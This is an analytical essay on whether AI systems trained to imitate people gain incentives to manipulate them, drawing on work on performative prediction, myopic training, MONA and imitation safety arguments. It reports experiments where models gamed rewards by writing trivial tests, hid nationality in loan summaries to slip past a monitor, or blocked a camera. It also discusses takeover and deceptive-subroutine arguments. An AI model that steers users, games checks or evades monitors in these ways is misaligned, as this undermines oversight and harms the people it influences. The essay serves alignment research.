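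The categories can overlap when the person being imitated is also the judge. HumanLM used people's ratings of how closely an imitator's replies resembled their own, but only for evaluation. Suppose a developer trained an imitator on such ratings. If it talked to the same people every day, it could score well by persuading them that its replies were what they would have said. The same words would then fool the judge and change the person. A new judge with a record of the person's own replies could catch the mistake at first, but not once the person had started writing the way the imitator did.

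## Which training procedures pass the incentive on

Even if an imitator scores higher when the person becomes more predictable, training won't make it manipulative unless the training procedure connects the imitator's influence on the person to the higher scores that follow. Some procedures make that connection by design, and others can make it even though they aren't meant to.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

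Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three senses in which a system can have an incentive. An incentive is **present** if a behaviour would raise the score. It is **revealed** if, given enough capacity and training, the learning process would produce that behaviour more often than chance, and **hidden** if it wouldn't. It is **pursued** if the system behaves that way. For example, a model would do better on a test if it had memorized the answers. Developers keep the answers out of training, so the incentive is present but hidden. A revealed incentive may still not be pursued, because the behaviour is hard to learn or training ends too early.

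Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own behaviour. An imitator can cause it by changing what a person does in a given situation, or by changing which people and situations it encounters. The shift isn't always bad. A good collision alarm changes its own input data because drivers brake when they hear it.

Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, which may still happen by accident. It also doesn't give the system a reason to keep people as they are. Krueger and colleagues think this is often an advantage, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

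### Behavioural cloning on recorded data

Behavioural cloning has no later, easier person for credit to come from, because the recorded actions can't change. The incentive is absent, not just hidden. (Whether a cloned system could acquire the motive internally is a separate question.)

The incentive is present if the developer trains later versions on people who have used the imitator. Whether it is also revealed depends on how the developer trains those versions.

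### Online learning

An online learner predicts the person's next action, sees what the person does, adjusts itself and carries on. Suppose the prediction affects the action. If p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and ℓ(a) is the imitator's loss when they do, the expected loss is the sum of p(a)ℓ(a) over all the actions. A small adjustment to the imitator then changes the expected loss in two ways:

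change in expected loss = Σ p(a) × (change in ℓ(a)) + Σ (change in p(a)) × ℓ(a)

The sum containing the change in ℓ is the learning term, which measures how much better the imitator would predict the person as they are. The sum containing the change in p is the influence term, which measures how much the loss would change because the person had changed.

Ordinary online learning uses only the learning term. It treats the action it has just seen as given and adjusts the imitator to predict that action better. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) describes this as placing a "stop-gradient" in front of the world, so training doesn't pass credit through the effects of a prediction.

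Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether a learner exploits such effects. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended answer is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now, so the trick lowers the total expected loss over two steps if the other number's variance is greater than 0.25. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never used it.

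### Retraining on people whom earlier versions influenced

Many developers retrain in batches instead of after every action. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when each version of a model changes the data for the next. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

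Suppose the shopper from the earlier example can see the imitator's forecast of whether she will read reviews or use the price filter. If it gives a 50 per cent chance that she will read reviews, she reads them 60 per cent of the time, and every 4 points added to that forecast make her 1 point more likely to read them. If the imitator forecasts 60 per cent, she reads reviews 62.5 per cent of the time. The developer retrains the imitator to forecast 62.5 per cent, and her rate rises to 63.1 per cent. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 63.3 per cent, where it is correct and retraining no longer changes it.

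Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of any model when each model's influence on the data is taken into account. For the shopper, the optimal forecast is 70 per cent. She then reads reviews only 65 per cent of the time, so the forecast is too high, but it makes her habits more regular. Its expected squared loss is 0.230, compared with 0.232 for the stable forecast.

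The example is a simplified version of a biased coin in their paper. The stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) above one half and the optimal forecast is μ/(1 − 2ε) above it, where μ is how far the person leans towards one option when the forecast is even, and ε is how strongly they respond to the forecast. The shopper has μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. The gap between the two forecasts grows as her response gets stronger.

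| Strength of response (ε) | Stable forecast | Optimal forecast | How often she reads reviews under the optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 63.3% | 70% | 65% |
| 0.375 | 66% | 90% | 75% |

Retraining is a search for the stable forecast. Each round treats the latest data as fixed, so no version is rewarded for having made the person easier for its successor to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the model's influence is weak enough. They also prove that if influence is weak, every stable point is close to every optimal point, so a learner that exploited its weak influence would not behave very differently from one that ignored it.

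Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. One of their examples amounts to a contrary person, who always does something if the forecast is below 50 per cent and never does it otherwise. Retraining on this person produces forecasts that alternate between 100 per cent and zero. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there can also be several stable points. Where retraining ends up may then depend on where it started.

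Even when the incentive stays hidden, retraining can make a person much more predictable. If the shopper's response were 0.8, her rate would rise to 68 per cent after the first forecast and 74.4 after the next, then approach 100. This would happen because she kept following the forecasts and the developer kept retraining on what she did, even though no version of the imitator was seeking that result. If she stopped responding to the forecasts, her old habits would return and the imitator would learn them at the next retraining.

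Other methods deliberately look for the optimal point. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that minimize the loss with the model's influence included. A developer may want this when the influence is harmless, but in an imitator it would pass on the incentive to change the person.

### Matching the person whom the system assists

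The same issue arises when a person works with the imitator's help. Suppose an accountant does her firm's accounts with suggestions from an imitator, and the firm trains it to reproduce her assisted work. If X is the imitator and H(X) is the accountant assisted by X, the aim is a fixed point, X = H(X), where the imitator alone does what the two of them do together. Iterated amplification, a training method associated with Christiano, has this structure. People answer questions with help from the current system, and the next system learns to imitate their answers.

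Training can close a gap between the imitator and the accountant by changing how the imitator does the accounts, or by changing its suggestions so that the accountant works in a way it can match. For example, persuading her to file everything under three headings would help close the gap.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a forum exchange with Rohin Shah of DeepMind that a process optimizing directly for such a fixed point would have an incentive to manipulate the human. He said iterated amplification doesn't quite optimize this way, because it adjusts only the X on the left and takes the assisted person's answers as given. He suspected that some optimization, though perhaps much less, might still pass through the person over many rounds. He also said he was confused about how chasing a moving target differs from looking for a fixed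 point.

The shopper example partly answers this question. Retraining the system as her behaviour shifts stops at 63.3 per cent, because it doesn't account for the forecast's effect on her. Minimizing the loss directly does account for that effect, so it leads to 70 per cent and makes her easier to predict.

Garrabrant was also concerned about what a system learns even if it has no incentive to manipulate anyone, because predicting people in many situations takes much the same knowledge as manipulating them. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), a moderated conversation published by Bensinger, he worried that someone inspecting a system's internal workings would struggle to tell acceptable reasoning about people from manipulation. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. For example, a system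 that does physics needs to know little about people, while one that does marketing needs to know a lot. Shah's view offers little reassurance about an imitator, which has to model people because its task is to predict a person.

### Myopic reinforcement learning

A myopic learner counts only the current step's reward, which is the same as using a discount factor of 0. So, as in the A/B example, an act that makes the person easier to imitate later shouldn't get credit for that effect.

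A short horizon doesn't help if the person sees the imitator's output and reacts within the same step. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a reinforcement learner behaves differently from an ordinary online learner here. The reinforcement learner tries a forecast and receives whatever score results, including any part that comes from the forecast's effect on the person. A system that tried many forecasts on the shopper and kept the one with the best average score would settle on 70 per cent, even if it gave future scores no weight. For a short horizon to help, the developer has to end the step before the person can react.

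Krueger and colleagues tested whether supposedly myopic learners ignore the future. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next.

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, so a myopic agent should defect. The researchers wanted this behaviour because cooperation in this test represents giving up some reward now to make a later round easier. With a discount factor of 0 and a standard policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each move directly, the agent almost always learned to defect.

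Q-learning, another common method, was less reliable. It estimates the average reward for each move and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. An agent tends to repeat its previous move, so most of its defections follow earlier defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows earlier cooperation and earns 0. Cooperation then looks better than it is. The agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and the problem persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

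The researchers had to set up those failures by giving the agent an artificial memory of a defection that went badly and starting it as though it had just cooperated. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee defection. An imitator that had been influencing someone for a while could likewise record good scores alongside its influencing acts, and a learner that only averaged scores might credit those acts.

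### Long-horizon reinforcement learning

Long-horizon reinforcement learning is designed to credit earlier acts for later rewards. If the developer rewards an imitator for its total agreement with a live labeller over many rounds, training makes every act in a high-scoring sequence more likely. In the A/B example, this includes the influencing act, even though it scores nothing itself. Training therefore reveals the incentive if the discount factor is high enough.

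Language models can learn two-step strategies of this kind. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model rewarded each test for being valid and correct, but didn't check whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model being trained learned to write correct but very simple tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

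The model lowered the standard, a list of tests, at one step and met it at the next, much as an imitator would by changing a person and then copying them. A list of tests is far easier to change than a person, however. The researchers also told the model at the outset that it was a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve, and they think this subtly affected its learning.

In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, which let it use the information later without triggering a monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply.

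### What a shorter horizon costs

The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the system only on the reward for its current step, but adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system learns to choose the action a that maximizes

immediate reward for a + overseer's approval of a

The overseer can think far ahead, but must base its approval on a prediction of how the action will turn out, without seeing the result. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control states and rewards at the current step and every later one, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only those at the current step.

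MONA prevented the two-step strategy in both language-model experiments. On the programming problems, the model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward than the ordinary one but did better on the held-back tests. On the loan applications, it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

The third experiment used a grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn the reward twice. The researchers varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it was trained to look. When the approval was accurate, a one-step agent did the task as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons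 it still did well without blocking the camera.

The main drawback is that a MONA agent won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognize as good. For example, the researchers think MONA would probably not have found a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they thought the risks were too small to justify the loss of performance.

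An imitator should lose less from a short horizon than most systems do. The person it copies already plans ahead, so the imitator can learn to take the first step of a long plan because the person would take it, without being rewarded for how the plan turns out. A short horizon is a greater disadvantage when the developer wants the imitator to do better than the person.

Under MONA, the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action or by cheating within a single step, for instance by writing code that contains the expected test answers. The approval can also bring back the problem that the short horizon removed. In a further loan experiment, the approval depended on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the agent's summary, and the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model used nationality. A developer who approved an imitator's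 actions by watching how the person behaved afterwards would make the same mistake, because actions that made the person easier to match would earn more approval.

The experiments assume that good approval is available. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rechecked the published results for the camera grid, where ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and MONA with perfect approval never cheated. He then replaced the perfect approval with a learned model of it. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have learned too little to cheat or to succeed.

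### Selection among many trained systems

A developer can undo the protection that a short horizon provides by choosing between finished systems. Suppose a hundred myopic imitators each work with a different person who chooses A and B equally often, and one of them happens to push its person towards A and then always picks A. By the end of the trial, it matches its person 90 per cent of the time, while the others match theirs half the time. If the developer keeps the imitator with the best recent score, that choice rewards influence even though no imitator was trained to look ahead.

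Krueger and colleagues studied population-based training, an automated version of this that trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, and continues training. Each learner's own training stays myopic.

After the researchers added this procedure, learners that had passed the two small tests often failed them by giving up present reward for future reward. They did this by predicting more than 0.5 in the two-number test and by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, the researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Failures were more common when selection happened more often and when the population was larger, because a larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner for selection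 to copy.

Some learners failed even when selection took place after every step, so a longer selection period can't be the whole explanation. Selection also depends on the correlation between a learner's current action and its probable earlier ones. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, so it is receiving the benefit. One that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 each round, less than the 0 that steady cooperators earn, and selection tends to replace it. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximized total reward over a set period, agents again learned to cooperate, but only if the period was longer than one step.

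Other kinds of selection could have the same effect. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search for the best learning algorithm that scores candidates by their total loss over an episode. Such a search would favour algorithms that use their own influence.

### The news simulation

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and a small neural network predicts which article they will click. The network uses its predictions to choose the top article, and the user clicks an article based on their interests. The network then learns from that click by ordinary supervised learning. Its accuracy is in effect a live imitation score, because it measures how well the network predicts what the user does after seeing its choice.

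The network can affect users in two ways. Showing an article to one type of user always increases that type's interest in similar articles. Users also become more likely to return in proportion to their interest in the top article, so some types come to dominate the service. In the main experiment, this loyalty changed ten times as fast as interests did.

The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 networks each, with and without selection. In the trials with selection, they replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate every ten steps and changed nothing else about how the networks learned. Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a service typically had only one type of user left.

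The researchers also compared networks at the same accuracy, because more accurate networks might change users more for reasons unrelated to selection. Networks trained with selection had changed users more than ordinary networks had when accuracy was above 60 per cent, but less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence.

The researchers wrote the rules by which articles changed users, so the simulation guaranteed that users would change, and its evidence is about how much selection added to that change. The results held for other settings only if the users started out roughly evenly divided between types and their loyalty changed faster than their interests. Part of the effect came from replacing some users with others. An imitator of one person can't do that, but it could still steer that person into situations where they are easier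 to predict.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that they don't stay to benefit from the effects of their own actions. With N learners and N copies, learner i spends step t in copy (i + t) mod N, so each learner moves to the next copy at every step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

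When learners are swapped in the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates loses 0.5 and the next learner to arrive gains 1. Cooperation then helps a rival, so selection no longer favours it. Swapping reduced the undesirable behaviour in both small tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, and it prevented all the Q-learning failures. It worked less well with ten learners and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

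In the news simulation, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under selection. Without selection, it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the service start with the same users, but these groups diverge as different networks influence them, so a network that has learned to predict one group may do badly with the next. The researchers concluded that the method doesn't suit this environment.

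An imitator of a particular person would face the same difficulty from the start. The method needs interchangeable copies of the environment, but there is only one of the person. A developer could rotate imitators among different people, but each would then have to learn to predict all of them and would have less chance to learn any one person's habits. Rotating several imitators around the same person wouldn't work either, because one imitator's influence on the person would last through the others' turns and still be there when the first one came back.

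## Whether training on recorded behaviour is enough

Training an imitator by behavioural cloning on old records gives it no reward for changing anyone. But the system may later be deployed among people, where its behaviour will depend on what it learned. It may have learned to copy the person in the records or to make its predictions come true by any available means, and its behaviour on the records would look the same either way.

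### What recorded data can reward

Language models first learn to predict text that people have already written. During this training, a model's predictions don't affect the text it sees next, according to the post *I don't think language models will take actions to make future tokens easier to predict*. The post answers the worry that a model could lower its loss by persuading people to train it with more computing power and data.

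*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this kind of training "consequence-blind", which it distinguishes from short-sighted. Training improves a model's accuracy over a whole sequence of text, so a calculation the model makes at one word can help it predict much later words, though it can't change what those words are.

The protection weakens once model-written text enters the training data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that some newer language-model systems help generate and select their own training examples, so updating the model also changes the data it will learn from next.

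### The argument from attention

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction even though it learned only from human examples. They reject all six. The one they trace to Yudkowsky goes like this:

1. Imitating someone means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
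3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and put all available resources towards the goal.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognize this and do it.

If this is right, an imitator could seek control over people even though no score ever rewarded it for influencing them. It could then make them as predictable as it chose.

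Yudkowsky's own text, a 2008 blog post called *Dreams of Friendliness*, discusses the common suggestion that an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, wouldn't need any goals. Yudkowsky replied that the AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to find out, make sense of what it observes and pick one answer from all the possible ones. This matches the steps about attention and accuracy well. The post doesn't mention imitation or claim that control over humanity serves most goals, although it warns that powerful optimization has side effects nobody foresees.

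Yudkowsky also mentions a danger that is closer to corruption of the person than a takeover is. A badly built oracle might replace its questioners with easier ones by filling the universe with "tiny users asking tiny questions" that it could answer quickly and with few resources. He gives this as a passing example of a naive design and doesn't argue for it.

In the comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and a commenter called Vladimir disagreed about whether prediction leads to control. Legg described a passive predictor that takes in data, updates an enormous probability distribution and halts, and he compared it to a file-compression program. Vladimir answered that forming accurate beliefs is a goal like any other, so it brings the usual subgoal of acquiring resources. Legg couldn't see why a program that runs and then stops would want anything.

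Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that a program searching for better ways to predict might find one that works well because it contains a self-improving AI or breaks into other computers. Legg accepted that this could be a problem for a program that runs whatever code it discovers, but he had a simpler machine in mind. Yudkowsky asked whether that machine could work out Newton's laws, and Legg guessed that its most basic version could not. Today's neural networks fall somewhere between the two, because training searches through a vast number of possible calculations, but within a structure that the developers have fixed.

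### Why a good copy would not take over the world

Before answering the six arguments, Cohen and Hutter argue briefly that an advanced imitator probably won't seize control and let everyone die, because it will probably imitate people well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept everyone's extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. Anyone who disagrees needs to explain how training a system to be indistinguishable from humans could produce such a poor imitation.

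This argument is strong for extinction but weaker for ordinary influence, because people influence one another all the time. Suppose a person asks colleagues to stick to a routine in one message out of 100, and the imitator does it in two. This doubles the number of requests colleagues receive but adds only 0.003 nats per message to the imitator's expected log loss. A judge who knew both rates would have to read about 770 of the imitator's messages, on average, before the evidence favoured the imitator as their author by 20 to 1.

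A low average loss also does not rule out rare acts that the person would never commit. If the imitator gives such an act a 0.1 per cent chance at each decision, its expected loss rises by only 0.001 nats per decision, but it has a 63 per cent chance of committing the act at least once in 1,000 decisions. Random slips are very unlikely to produce a takeover, which would need a long series of coordinated steps, but a single message might be enough to change one person's habits.

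The argument also assumes that the imitator will be accurate in the situations it meets after training. Some readers have objected that nobody has data on what people do when they suddenly gain power over everyone else, so any prediction of it is a guess. An imitator of an office worker may never face that situation, but it will face others that the records don't cover.

### Would the system know that it affects anyone?

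Cohen and Hutter answer the attention argument by attacking its last two steps. They point out that gaining power is mainly useful for long-term goals, while making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal. Most of their reply, however, is about what the attention-directing part of the system, which I will call the subroutine, would believe about its own choices:

1. To pursue a goal, the subroutine needs a model of what its choices do.
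2. If two models explain its experience equally well and one is much simpler, it is unlikely to take the complicated one seriously.
3. In a narrow model, its choices affect only the calculation that produces the prediction, and the model ends when the calculation does. In a broad model, its choices control a physical computer on Earth and can affect the world around it.
4. Its choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before the calculation finished. Engineers take great care to build computers that way. If some pattern of calculation could leak out through the hardware, there would have to be a first time, and until then the subroutine would have no reason to look for the leak.
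5. The narrow model therefore explains everything the subroutine has experienced. Because it is also simpler, the subroutine won't think of its choices as affecting the outside world, and won't try to use them that way.

An obvious objection is that to predict people, a system has to understand the world very well, including the computer it runs on. It would then have the broad model without having to learn anything more.

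Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine has to work out what would happen under each option to choose between them, including the ones it won't take. Even a complete description of the Earth contains only the choice the subroutine actually makes. They also argue that any model used for choosing needs a rule for how a choice enters the model, which the laws of physics don't supply. The broad model therefore needs an extra rule, "my choice sets the state of this particular computer", which makes it more complicated.

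They are probably right that the extra rule adds complexity, but they don't estimate how much. The addition might be small for a system trained on a lot of text about computers, neural networks and how companies deploy them. But a fixed file of past behaviour gives the system no reason to add the rule.

### When people respond to the outputs

The reply is weakest after the developer releases the system's outputs. The narrow model leaves out everything that happens after the calculation ends, on the assumption that none of it can affect the prediction's accuracy. That assumption holds when a program compares each prediction with a stored action, but not when the person reads the prediction before acting.

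Releasing the system doesn't by itself refute the reply. A subroutine that formed during training on records may carry on as before, with no goal beyond outputting the prediction. But Cohen and Hutter also say, in answering a different argument, that the subroutine "never observes the neural network impact the real world." That is true of a system trained on the Enron emails, but not of one retrained on people who have been using it, or even of a chatbot with frozen weights that can read its own earlier messages and the user's replies.

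We can estimate how quickly such evidence could build up for the shopper who becomes 1 percentage point more likely to read reviews for every 4 points added to the forecast. If the model that includes her reaction takes 10 more bits to describe than one in which she has a fixed habit, a predictor that favours simpler models would initially give it odds of about 1 to 1,000. If she sees forecasts of 40 and 80 per cent equally often, the evidence will, on average, bring those odds to even after about 1,300 of her choices. If she never sees a forecast, the odds will not become even, however many choices she makes.

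A system could learn that its forecasts affect a person without gaining a motive to influence her. To have that motive, it would also need the goal of correctly predicting what she eventually does, and ordinary retraining doesn't reward it for influencing her. Training on recorded behaviour therefore protects her well if the system is trained once, on records that predate it. It protects her much less if the system keeps learning from its own users, because the new data can teach it that its forecasts affect them.

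Cohen and Hutter also consider whether a hidden motive could survive training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had argued in 2019 that a subroutine with its own goal might behave well during training and pursue the goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator with such a subroutine would still need another part to work out what the person would do. During training, the subroutine's only useful job would be to approve that part's answer. This is a trivial task, so training should replace the subroutine with something simpler or put it to better use. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It is harder to make if the same parameters both imitate the person and serve the subroutine.

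### Copying someone who plans

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (David Krueger, 2019) argues that because people's decisions come partly from planning, a flexible system that imitates those decisions should learn something close to the way people plan, but probably not exactly that. It might plan towards the wrong goal or without a human's limits. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or value an outcome only up to a point, and the system might learn the planning without the limit.

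Suppose the accountant could get her colleagues to file everything the same way, which would take her ten hours and save her two hours a year. If she plans only one year ahead, she won't do it. A system that had learned to plan as she does, but with no end date, might start reorganizing her colleagues' filing, because after five years the time saved would exceed the time spent. This would make people more regular even though the system wasn't trying to raise its imitation score.

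Krueger was quite uncertain about the argument. He noted that small mistakes in copying a person might be harmless, and that developers could choose to train only kinds of models that don't plan.

Cohen and Hutter restate his worry in terms of simplicity. "Achieve this as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would", so a learner might settle on the first. They reply that the records would rule out the simpler idea. If the accountant has repeatedly passed up changes that would pay off in five years, modelling her as a planner with no end date predicts her badly. A system might imitate her in most situations and plan without limits in a few others, but that would be a more complicated explanation of the records than one in which she always acts like herself. They add that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from perfect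 planning.

Cohen had made a similar point in an online discussion with Krueger. A predictor that weighs hypotheses about a person would immediately discard the hypothesis that the person is a ruthless superhuman planner, since nobody has seen them behave that way. Krueger thought this was a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was. He imagined a neural network that learns in jumps, first discovering planning in general and only later learning human limits and shortcuts, and thought there might be a dangerous period in between. With recorded data, the system normally isn't acting on anyone while it learns, so such a period matters mainly if the developer stops training too early.

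A commenter on *Imitation learning considered unsafe* suggested another defence, which is to have a judge catch a dangerous planner. If the imitated person could seize an AI laboratory by force but never does, even a simple judge should recognize that an imitator that does so isn't that person. Subtler plans might require a judge that can inspect the imitator's internal workings. Krueger replied that he didn't expect anyone to achieve indistinguishable imitation on a deadline, and was worried about the systems people would actually build. That seems fair, and it is also relevant to Cohen and Hutter's argument, which relies heavily on the assumption that the imitation is very good.

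### Four routes to exploiting influence

Hudson asks how a predictor could come to exploit its effect on outcomes when its developers don't deliberately train it to, and lists four routes:

1. The system searches among possible predictions, by design or because it has learned to, and picks the one with the best expected score.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects for influence, such as population-based training or economic competition.
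3. The system learns only from historical data, but its developers then deploy it where it knows it can influence the outcome, and it generalizes badly.
4. Developers produce powerful systems by some process other than gradient-based updates.

Selection and other training processes can reward influence only if they score systems on people who have seen the outputs. Training on a fixed file of recorded behaviour favours whichever system best predicts the file. A system that has never been scored on live people could therefore come to influence them only through search or bad generalization, which are most effective in combination.

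Suppose a system learns from records of the shopper made before she saw any forecasts, when she read reviews 60 per cent of the time. At least three rules would forecast 60 per cent on those records, but they give different forecasts once she can see the system's forecasts.

| Rule the system has learned | Forecast it shows her | How often she then reads reviews | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
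| Report how often she did it in the records | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| Give a forecast that is still accurate after she sees it | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| Give whichever forecast has the lowest expected loss | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

Training on the records can't distinguish between these rules, since all three have the same loss there. Which rule the system learns depends on how easily the network can represent each one and how easily training can find it. Cohen and Hutter's simplicity argument favours the first rule, which needs no model of the forecast's effects. The third requires the system to represent the fact that she will see the forecast, predict her reaction and compare several forecasts before choosing. A weak system can't do this. A system that already plans and models how people are using it might need to learn little more to follow the third rule, so the protection could weaken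 as systems become more capable.

A developer can also build the search into the program. If the program generates several forecasts, estimates how each would score after the shopper has seen it, and displays the one with the best estimated score, it will follow the third rule even though its predictor learned only from records.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this directly, by training a predictor only on records, releasing it to people who respond to its outputs, and checking whether it chooses those outputs for their influence. Recent research on performative prediction mostly takes the learner's objective as given. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025), for example, compares learners that do and don't account for their own influence. Those that do may accept a more biased forecast,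 or push the average outcome towards an extreme, because this leaves less uncertainty in future data. The analysis assumes that objective, so it can't show whether a learner trained on records would acquire it. Watching real users wouldn't settle the question either, because a predictor can change its environment without deliberate manipulation, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* stresses.

An earlier experiment by Murphy and others looked for steering in fine-tuned language models, testing whether a model's choices anticipate later words in the same text. Even a clear positive result would fall well short of showing that a model changes a person so that it can predict them in a later conversation.

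Hudson's experiment comes closer, though it used a small simulation. A model predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose the actions with the best predicted results. Hudson first trained models with credit for their effect on the decision, and they learned to steer it towards actions whose results were easy to predict. He then removed that credit, which he compares to training only on historical data. The steering declined, but more slowly and less completely than when he made two predictions from the same model compete. He also reports no major change in the results when models had first trained on historical data, so this apparently didn't stop them from learning to steer later. The experiment is evidence that historical training can be slow to remove steering that models have already learned, but not that it causes them to steer.

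Many current systems are trained on more than recorded data. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, note that leading language models are trained first to predict and then by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the original predictive model. They show that this penalty can be an unreliable safeguard when the original model is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person. One possible reason follows from the earlier arithmetic. If the imitator gives a 0.1 per cent chance to an act the person would never take, a reinforcement learner can take that act for a one-off penalty of about 6.9 nats, and may gain more than that in reward. An argument that pure imitation is safe therefore doesn't cover HumanLM or MIMESIS, because both went through reinforcement learning.

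The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run in a simulation. Researchers could train a forecaster on records of people who never saw a forecast, give it information about how a new person responds to forecasts, and see which forecasts it shows that person. The three rules would be easiest to tell apart with people who respond strongly to forecasts.

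## Scoring against a person the system could not influence

Training on old records favours any imitator that predicts them well, including one that would steer people once they could see its output. Developers can try to remove the reward for steering by using counterfactual scoring, which compares the imitator's output with what the person would have done without its influence. Proposals differ in how much of that influence they exclude and in how they find out what the person would have done without it.

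### Tracing the path from the act to the score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) works out a system's incentives from a causal influence diagram. Some nodes stand for the system's decisions, some for the rewards it tries to maximize, and the rest for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

In a causal diagram of live imitation, arrows run from the imitator's first act to the person's habits, from those habits to the person's next action, and from that action to the score. The imitator's own next act also has an arrow to the score, because the score compares it with the person's action. The first act can therefore affect the score by changing the person's habits.

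Everitt and colleagues say a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every policy that maximizes its expected reward,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward, and U_{X_d} is the reward the system would get if X alone took the value it would have had after some decision d. In the A/B example with ten later rounds, the best plan is to influence the person and then always pick A, for an expected total of 9.0. If the imitator acted the same way but the person had the habits they would have had without the influencing act, the total would be 5.0. Because the totals differ, the imitator has an instrumental control incentive on the person's habits.

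The researchers prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it has a path from the decision to a reward that passes through X. The definition excludes things the system would benefit from controlling but can't. For example, an imitator would score better if the person had always been predictable, but it can't change the person's past. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticizes an earlier definition for counting such cases and so overstating the incentives that shape a system's behaviour.

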